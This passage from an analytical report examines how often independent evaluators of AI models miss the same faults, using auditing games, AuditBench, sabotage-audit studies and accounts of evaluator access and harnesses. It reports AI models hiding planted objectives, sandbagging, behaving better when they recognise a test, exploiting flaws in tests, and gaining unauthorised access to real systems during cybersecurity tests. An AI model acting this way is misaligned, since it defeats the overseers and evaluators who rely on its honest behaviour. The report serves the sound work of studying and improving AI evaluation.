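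### Outside testers with different assignments

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the outside testing of GPT-5. Different organisations examined whether the model could work alone for long periods, scheme, evade oversight, plan laboratory work or carry out cyberattacks. METR, for example, measured the length of the tasks the model could complete. OpenAI gave the testers early versions of the model. Testers working on cybersecurity and biology also received versions without safeguards. Several organisations could read the model's reasoning.

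OpenAI arranged for the organisations to test for different risks, which is a form of forced diversity. It reduces the chance that nobody examines a particular risk. But a virology test can't reveal hacking ability, so even with many testers, few may have had a chance to find any given fault. For some risks there may have been only two searches, one by OpenAI and one by an outside organisation. Differences between the testers' findings are also weak evidence of different blind spots, because the testers were answering different questions.

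OpenAI gave the testers some of its own results to show where the model had improved. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by an industry body of frontier model developers, similarly suggests telling people who attack a model's safeguards about known weaknesses, so they don't waste effort. Sharing this information is sensible if the aim is to find more faults, but it removes the overlap that capture–recapture relies on and may draw the testers' attention to the same parts of the model.

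OpenAI tested how dangerous gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, could become if someone retrained it for harmful purposes. Few outside organisations have the equipment and skills for these experiments, so OpenAI ran them itself and asked outsiders to review its methods and results. The reviewers recommended changes, and OpenAI adopted some of them. NASA's analysts worked in much the same way when they reviewed the Shuttle developers' tests. Reviewers can notice a badly designed or missing experiment, but they have no results of their own that might contradict the developer's.

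| Models tested | Testers | Access | Findings | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, o3 and other OpenAI models | OpenAI and Anthropic | Anthropic tested released models, with some safeguards relaxed | Chat models easier to misuse; some sycophancy | Much of it matched what OpenAI already knew |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Anthropic and OpenAI | OpenAI used the public interface, with some safeguards relaxed | Good at keeping to operators' instructions; many refusals | Both companies found that reasoning models resist jailbreaks |
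| GPT-5 | OpenAI, METR and others | Early versions, some without safeguards or with visible reasoning | Separate assessments of separate risks | Little opportunity, because the assignments differed |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI and outside reviewers | OpenAI's methods and results | Gaps in the method, some of which OpenAI corrected | None to measure, because the reviewers did not repeat the experiments |

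OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results. It also reviews and approves what they publish, to protect confidential information and check accuracy. By IEEE's criteria, this review limits the assessors' managerial independence, and accepting payment limits their financial independence. Because of the review, a comparison of published reports could understate what the organisations found.

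OpenAI also works with government institutes in the United States and Britain. Government testers have less commercial reason to keep quiet about problems they find, but several institutes can still miss the same problems. If they all ran the same tests on a model, matching results would mainly show that they had run the tests correctly.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and others try to identify it. This is the AI counterpart of planting faults in a program. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), training a model to exploit flaws in how its behaviour was scored and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered the objective.

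Only one of the four teams missed the planted objective, so no two teams shared a miss, but a single objective can't show how strongly the teams' misses were correlated. The team that failed may have been less skilled, less well equipped or unlucky. The researchers couldn't repeat the game with the same people, who by then knew the answer.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes the same game with AI agents in place of people. An agent can begin each attempt with no memory of the last one. A single agent identified the objective 13 per cent of the time. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, they identified it 42 per cent of the time. Four independent attempts would have about the same chance of at least one success (1 − 0.87⁴ = 43 per cent), so the many agents seem to have done about as well as four independent ones. The comparison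 is rough, because the pooled system also had to pick out the right answer from the agents' reports. But the agents tended to fixate on their early hypotheses, and if many of them fixated on the same wrong one, extra agents would have added little.

Anthropic found that two kinds of tool were key to the agents winning the game, one for examining the model's internal computations and one for searching its training data. An organisation with neither kind would probably do badly however many agents it ran.

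Anthropic also built an agent that writes tests for a behaviour someone has named. Its tests failed to distinguish models with the behaviour from models without it in 12 per cent of runs. Most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours, so two runs would both fail more often than the 1.4 per cent expected if failures were independent. A third agent, which looked for anything worrying, found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read many suspicious conversations to confirm them.

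### One investigator with different tools

Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models, planting one of 14 hidden behaviours in each, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests, or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then examined each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

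The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs when it could only chat with the model. One of the other tools, Petri, is a program that holds many probing conversations with a model and summarises the most suspicious ones. Giving the investigator these summaries lowered its success rate to 30.9 per cent, but they helped with some behaviours that chatting often missed. In 41 of 64 runs with Petri, the investigator recognised models that defer to users even when the users are wrong, compared with 17 runs with chat alone. For models that withhold information to protect animals, it succeeded in 37 runs with Petri and 60 with chat alone.

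These counts can be used to estimate how often two investigators would both miss a behaviour, assuming their misses are independent for each of the two behaviours.

| Investigators | Deference missed | Animal welfare missed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, chat alone | 73% | 6% | 39.8% |
| One, with Petri | 36% | 42% | 39.1% |
| Two, chat alone | 54% | 0.4% | 27.2% |
| Two, both with Petri | 13% | 18% | 15.4% |
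| One of each | 26% | 3% | 14.5% |

If the misses had been independent overall, a mixed pair would have missed 15.6 per cent, so the two methods had slightly opposite strengths. A customer planning to use chat alone twice could almost halve the shared misses by switching one investigator to Petri, but one planning to use Petri twice would gain very little from switching one to chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues singled out these two behaviours because the methods differed so much on them, so the benefit of mixing is probably smaller for most other behaviours. The 64 runs also covered four differently trained models for each behaviour. If some of those models were harder to investigate than others, the true rates of shared misses are probably higher.

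Organisations that work from the same set of Petri results could also waste time on the same false lead. Investigators who read Petri's summaries questioned the model themselves only about a third as often as those using chat alone, and half of them used their questions to follow up ideas from Petri, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. All the runs on a given model used the same 50 conversations.

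For some behaviours, changing the investigator's tool helped far more than repeating the same test. By chatting alone, the investigator identified one of the models sceptical of AI regulation in only one of 16 runs. A tool that picks out topics in the model's internal activity raised this to eight runs, and a tool that starts the model's replies for it in many different ways raised it to 15. At a success rate of one in 16, it would take 11 chat-only investigators to match one investigator with the first tool, and 43 to match one with the second. Sixteen runs are too few for precise estimates, but chance is unlikely to explain differences this large.

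On the hardest models, however, the investigator did worse with nine of the 12 added tools than with chat alone, and no tool improved its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. Different methods may still have found different behaviours, as they did with Petri, but a customer could not have relied on better tools to make up for a failed search.

All 13 methods also relied on one investigator model, and other Claude models had written the training material for the hidden behaviours. Tests by separate organisations would vary more than these methods did if the organisations chose different investigators, but might vary less if they all chose the same model and the same popular tool.

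### How the planting affects the result

In software, planted faults can be much easier to find than real ones. *AuditBench* directly measures how much the method of planting matters, because Sheshadri and colleagues planted the same 14 behaviours in different ways. They trained some models on documents describing the behaviour and others on example conversations. They also used a weaker and a stronger method of teaching the models not to confess. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest.

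Suppose an evaluator finds ten real faults in a new model and uses these success rates to estimate how many it missed. The estimate is about nine using the rate for the easiest group and about 35 using the rate for the hardest. Nobody knows whether real faults are more like the easiest group, the hardest group, or something in between. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise more diffusely in training.

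While checking 11,060 transcripts for unexpected behaviour, the researchers also found an unintended fault. Some models kept writing after finishing a reply and invented the user's next message. This happened in about a fifth of the transcripts they sampled. A mistake in the training data caused the fault, and the researchers corrected it before repeating the experiments. The investigator got no credit for noticing this, because success meant naming the behaviour that the researchers had in mind.

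False alarms matter too. In *AuditBench*, an investigator could make nine wrong guesses without penalty, so the success rates would look worse to a customer who had to check every guess. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests. The team classified only one model correctly, missing one that underperformed and wrongly accusing all three honest ones. After 80 more hours of work, and with permission to retrain the models, it got two right. Taylor and colleagues note that, with ten models and only one team of testers, they could not estimate detection rates, let alone how often two teams would fail together.

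### Sabotage that every auditor missed

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) provides the closest thing to a shared-miss rate for AI auditing. Its records of AI safety research contained 33 planted acts of sabotage, and nine AI auditors and three to six people checked each record. Thirteen of the 33 acts were not fully identified by any auditor, human or AI, which is a shared-miss rate of 39 per cent. Five of those 13 were among the 17 major acts.

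A second auditor helped about as much as in the experiments on software testing. Single human audits scored an average of 21.9 per cent for identifying the sabotage, and the better of two audits scored an average of 33.9 per cent. Two independent audits would have scored up to 39 per cent, so the second audit brought the score to about the level expected from 1.7 independent audits. The 1.7 figure may be slightly too low, because the auditors seem to have received partial credit, and two partly correct answers don't add up to a complete one. Pooling all the human audits raised the score to 47 per cent, less than the 52 per cent that even three independent audits could have reached.

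The auditors had different strengths, but these did not fully make up for each other's weaknesses. People fully identified one act of sabotage that no AI auditor had identified even partially. More capable models generally did better. Combining two audit methods raised the score by 8 to 10 percentage points for each of three leading models. The pooled scores assume that someone could pick out the correct explanation from conflicting reports, so a real customer would gain less.

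The human audits were also not fully independent of the AI audits. The human auditors could read AI audits of the same record, which may have helped them or led them to make the same mistakes. They learned what the sabotage had been after finishing each audit, so they may all have started looking for similar sabotage in later records.

The figure of 39 per cent doesn't directly apply to organisations that test a released model. The auditors all received the same records, so most of their misses were probably failures to recognise evidence they had. Organisations that test a model must also think of inputs that reveal the fault. This could make them miss more faults, or they could have fewer misses in common because they tried different inputs. Calculating a rate for them would require knowing which faults the model contained and which ones each organisation missed. OpenAI's accounts of the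 exchange with Anthropic and of GPT-5's outside tests provide neither.

*Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a smaller experiment in which models from four companies each looked three times for five defects planted in a short specification. The models found almost the same defects, which the paper interprets as evidence against a shared blind spot. Each company's model did well, but all the misses involved the same two defects, which the paper had expected to be hardest. The difficulty models predict that kind of clustering, and with only five defects there was little room for any other pattern.

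### What auditing proposals ask for

The Frontier Model Forum gives three reasons to bring in an outside assessor: to confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests or reviewing its reasoning, to test the model's safety with different methods, or to supply expertise the developer lacks. Developers can use one or more of these. For models far from any dangerous threshold, the Forum says confirmation alone may be enough.

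Repeating the developer's tests often exposes programming errors, biased scoring, or results that depend on the exact wording of a prompt, according to the Forum. But repeating them cannot reveal a fault that they could never trigger. The Forum also says that agreement between independent parties adds confidence if they have used different methods. It does not require different methods, however, and it allows a developer's own staff to carry out this kind of assessment if they are sufficiently independent of the team that ran the original tests.

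Brundage and colleagues ask for more separation from the developer. They want standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, which is not yet feasible, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The levels measure how far an auditor must trust the developer, so two auditors could reach the highest level but use the same tools and miss the same problems.

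In their summary of the proposal, Brundage and colleagues let auditors choose their own methods but do not ask them to use different methods from one another. The proposal also includes accreditation and a body to oversee auditors, and the Forum wants shared benchmarks to make results comparable. These measures could improve the average audit and prevent careless ones, but they could also make auditors more alike unless the standards allow or reward unusual methods.

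*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) gives more weight to the risk that auditors will miss the same faults. It proposes grading an audit on who conducts it, which AI model the auditor relies on, and what evidence the auditor has. The weakest of the three sets the overall grade. The proposal draws on Eckhardt and Lee's work and on the finding that nine AI judges were worth about two independent ones. Even an audit by an entirely separate organisation would get a poor grade if its AI auditor were the same model it was auditing. But each grade applies to a single audit, so two organisations that both relied on a third company's model could each earn a good grade and still miss the same faults.

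## How AI evaluation differs from software testing, and what evaluators share

Most of the evidence on shared misses comes from people who examined ordinary programs. AI evaluators work under different conditions, some of which make them more likely to all miss the same fault.

### Working without a specification

Software testers can compare a program with its specification, though the specification is also a common source of shared faults. AI evaluators often have no equivalent. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), proposes a possible substitute, which starts with mapping each pathway to harm, such as how a model's coding ability might help someone attack critical infrastructure. Evaluators would then set a threshold for each dangerous ability and decide in advance which test results would count as crossing it. AISI had only begun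 this work when it wrote the paper, and it thought the science was too young for evaluators to certify a model as safe.

Evaluators who have no common specification can't all inherit a mistake from one. They may also look for different things, as Anthropic did when it tested OpenAI's models in situations that OpenAI considered less conventional. But they can still share a mistaken idea of what to measure. Testing directly whether a model can help cause large-scale harm would be dangerous, so AISI sometimes measures related abilities instead, and says it must check these proxies carefully. Suppose several evaluators use written questions about laboratory work as a proxy for a model's ability to help someone in a laboratory. If the proxy is poor, they will all reach the same wrong conclusion, however different their questions are.

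AI evaluators may also choose the same risks. AISI's early priorities were chemical and biological misuse, cyberattacks, effects on society, models that act autonomously, and the strength of safeguards. These are sensible priorities, but an evaluator elsewhere would probably choose similar ones. AI evaluators may therefore share fewer misses than software testers do on the risks they all take seriously, but more on the risks none of them has considered. AISI also wants a shared framework of thresholds, which would make results easier to compare. However, an omission from the framework would affect everyone who used it, as an omission from a software specification does.

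### Access that the developer controls

A company that buys a program can usually test its copy for as long as it likes, but an outside evaluator of an unreleased AI model has only the access the developer provides. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides this access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time. It proposes three levels of access, each including everything in the one before it.

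| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts, replies and written reasoning; versions without safety training; safeguards that the evaluator can switch off | The model's standing instructions, broad topics in its training data, statements about the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Retraining on the evaluator's own data; the probabilities of the words the model produces | Detailed descriptions of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days |
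| AL3 | A full view of the model's internal activity; retraining towards goals the evaluator sets | Full test reports and transcripts, a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

The 20 days come from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which that period is appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had used the deepest kind of access to a model that its developer keeps private.

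Limited access makes each evaluator miss more faults, and it makes evaluators more likely to miss the same ones. Some faults, such as backdoors (hidden triggers that change how a model behaves), are very hard to find by reading replies. According to Charnock and colleagues, even complete information about the training data doesn't make up for being unable to look inside the model. Five evaluators who can only exchange messages with a model will therefore probably all miss a backdoor in it.

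Lack of time has a similar effect. Charnock and colleagues observe that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, so they rely on existing tools such as public benchmarks and shared advice on writing prompts. If the developer changes the model before release, everyone who tested the earlier version will miss any fault the change introduced. Like NASA's analysts, evaluators who start from the developer's documents may adopt its assumptions.

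In its early account, AISI said it planned to cope with short deadlines by starting with automated tests that take a few days, then adding experts if the results were concerning or surprising. This saves effort, but if two organisations start with similar automated tests, both can miss the same fault and never ask their experts to look for it. AISI acknowledged that it did not know how often the automated tests would give false reassurance. It also asked developers for versions of their models without safety training, the ability to retrain models, and regular discussions with the developers' own testers.

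Access has since improved in some respects. AISI had published results for four models when it wrote its early account, while its later *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. They could not have caught problems that arose during training or the developer's internal use.

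Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a November 2026 agreement for six people from Apollo to work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine models during training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had less access and wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* using only Anthropic's report on its models. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers expect different terms in future.

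Apollo's staff may be able to find faults that no outsider could. But IEEE would probably class them as integrated checkers, whose technical independence is only conditional, and people who spend four months with a developer are more likely to come to share its blind spots. The arrangement seems most useful when other evaluators stay outside the developer.

### The harness around the model

To test an AI agent, an evaluator needs a harness, the software that connects the model to its instructions and tools, tracks its work and lets it retry failed steps. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) warns that the harness can determine whether an ability appears in a test. GPT-5.5, for example, did better on long cybersecurity tasks when the harness condensed earlier work to keep the relevant parts available.

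Results also depend on how much text a model is allowed to process. When AISI raised the limit in a simulated cyberattack from 10 million tokens (pieces of text) to 100 million, models' performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising at the higher limit. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million might have concluded that a model lacked an ability it had. Evaluators can also overestimate a model's ability. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours, but lowered the estimate to about six hours after excluding successes in which the model had exploited a flaw in the test.

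If evaluators build different harnesses, one may reveal an ability that the others miss, so it should be rarer for all of them to miss the same ability. But evaluators increasingly share parts of their harnesses. OpenAI advises them on how to get the best performance from its models and asks them to run at least one baseline test with Codex, its own coding agent. METR has moved its tests to Inspect, a free framework that AISI built. In June 2026 AISI released more of the software behind its evaluations.

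Sharing tools can still be worthwhile, because a good common harness may lower every evaluator's miss rate, but the reduction has to be large enough to outweigh the faults that the harness hides from everyone. Suppose three evaluators with poor harnesses of their own each miss half of all faults, independently of one another. Together they miss 12.5 per cent. If a better shared harness lowers each evaluator's miss rate to 30 per cent but hides the same 20 per cent of faults from all three, together they miss 20.2 per cent, so the group does worse even though each evaluator does better. OpenAI asks for Codex only as a minimum, so evaluators can avoid this problem by adding their own harnesses.

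A shared supplier can also introduce the same error into many tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, all during tests built by one outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

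Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. While gathering material to share with METR, it noticed that it had overlooked a set of transcripts, which contained the fourth. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. Having to assemble the records for METR therefore helped Anthropic find the missed incident before METR had examined anything.

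### Models that recognise a test

An ordinary program behaves the same way in a test as in use, given the same inputs and conditions, unless someone wrote it to do otherwise. An AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, even though nobody designed it to. This can mislead even evaluators who work independently and use different prompts, if the model detects all their tests.

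AISI now tracks this in its tests of unreleased models. In 96 per cent of runs in one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the results, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The report is based on AISI's paper *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, in which Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected.

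A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting differently. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, comes closer to measuring an effect. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored how strongly awareness of the test was connected to the model's behaviour. The score indicated a link to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier Claude models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the assessment gives little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. This matters because a link to a trivial choice would not hide anything.

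A small experiment posted on the forum LessWrong suggests the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt also said the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The notice made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57 and 53 per cent). Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

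At these rates, an evaluator who ran the task ten times without the notice would have a less than 2 per cent chance of seeing no shortcuts. With the notice, the chance would be 48 per cent. But the experiment took only a couple of days and used a single task. It also tested only one change to the prompt, which peralice picked from an earlier post as the most telling. Other tasks or wordings may show a smaller effect.

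Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct objective shifted its results substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect objective shifted them substantially in the other. This may explain why peralice's notice had an effect, since it mentioned behaviour as well as the benchmark. It also means that evaluators whose tests give a model the same wrong impression could all raise the same false alarm.

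Evaluators can also misinterpret the failures they do see. After Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people's systems during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran the model in simulated copies of the test for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation. It also attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to believe that nothing is real. If evaluators dismissed all such behaviour as a product of the simulation, they would all miss failures recorded in their own logs.

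Test awareness is probably the main reason evaluators are more likely to miss the same problems in AI than in software. Adding evaluators doesn't help much if the model recognises every test. Evidence from real use would help, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. But developers hold the records of real use, so outside evaluators need permission to examine them.

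### Repair and retraining

When a programmer fixes a fault, testers can rerun the test that exposed it and read the new code. Evaluators can also rerun a test after a developer retrains an AI model, but they have no corrected line of code to read. If the model passes, it may have lost the bad behaviour, or it may have learned to avoid it only in situations that resemble the test.

People who have studied the same model can disagree about whether retraining removed a failure or hid it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but disagreed on whether the reason was better training or awareness of the test. Apollo also reports that, in joint work with OpenAI, models could come to favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions as training went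 on. That makes hidden failures more plausible, but it doesn't show how often retraining hides them.

Suppose a model has 100 faults and the first evaluator finds 70. Retraining removes 35 of these but only hides the other 35 from the tests that found them. When the evaluator repeats the tests, the model passes them all, even though 65 faults remain. A second evaluator who reused those tests would find none of the 65, while one with different but equally good tests would find about 45.

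Retraining therefore makes sharing tests riskier than it is in software, which gives evaluators a reason to keep some private. AISI wanted guarantees that developers would not log its tests, and looked for ways to share results without revealing its full methods. OpenAI likewise recommends private or newly written tasks where possible, because models may have seen public ones in training. But developers will find a failure harder to correct if they know less about it.

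### Copies, reruns and internal examination

Other differences make it easier to keep evaluators from missing the same faults. A developer can give several evaluators identical copies of a model, so they can look for the same faults with different methods. Programs can be copied too, but the people in the software experiments could not forget a program they had already examined. An AI investigator can start each attempt with no memory of the last, as in the auditing games, so researchers can repeat a test with the same model and the same investigator and measure how often two methods miss the same fault.

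Rerunning a test is useful because models don't always behave the same way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 runs. If every run carried the same risk, an evaluator who ran the test once would have seen no unsanctioned actions 79 per cent of the time. With ten runs, that falls to about 10 per cent. According to AISI's early account, its experts usually tried each scenario only once because their time was expensive. Automated reruns of their best scenarios could therefore expose a good deal more.

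Tests must also be safe to repeat. After the Mythos 5 incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes AISI made before resuming them, including tighter limits on internet access. AISI had allowed that access so that models would have the tools a real attacker would have. If every evaluator restricts it in the same way, they could all miss behaviour that appears only when a model can reach the internet.

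Evaluators can also examine a model's internal activity. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes methods suited to different levels of access. With some access to internal activity, an evaluator can remove a concept from the model's internal representation and see whether the model behaves differently, or push its activity in a chosen direction, such as towards caution. With access to gradients, which measure how sensitive the model's output is to small changes, an evaluator can look for signs of a backdoor.

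Examining a model's internal activity lets AI evaluators test it without relying entirely on its replies. They might notice a fault that is hidden from everyone who only talks to the model. However, this activity is usually harder to understand than the source code that software testers can read. The main obstacle for now is that most outside evaluators don't have the access they need to use these methods on the most capable private models.

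### One common cause and three evaluators

In this invented example of how much a common cause such as test awareness could matter, three evaluators again each miss 30 per cent of a model's faults. If their misses were independent, together they would miss 2.7 per cent.

Now suppose that the model recognises all three evaluators' tests and hides a tenth of its faults from everyone. The evaluators miss each of the other faults independently, with probability 2/9. Each evaluator still misses 30 per cent overall, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 2/9 = 0.3. But the proportion that all three miss is

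0.1 + 0.9 × (2/9)³ = 89/810 ≈ 0.1099,

or 11.0 per cent, about four times the independent figure. The three evaluators are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and the common cause accounts for 91 per cent of their shared misses.

A customer could try to improve on this in several ways. In the table, an unaffected evaluator is one who also misses 30 per cent of faults, but independently of the common cause and of the other evaluators.

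| Change | Faults that everyone misses |
|---|---|
| None | 11.0% |
| Add a fourth evaluator affected by the common cause | 10.2% |
| Halve each evaluator's chance of missing the other faults | 10.1% |
| Replace one of the three with an unaffected evaluator | 4.3% |
| Add an unaffected fourth evaluator | 3.3% |

Even a hundred evaluators affected by the common cause would all miss the same 10 per cent of the faults. Adding an unaffected fourth evaluator would help more than adding another affected one, even if the unaffected one missed nine faults in ten, because the share of faults missed by all four would fall to 9.9 per cent.
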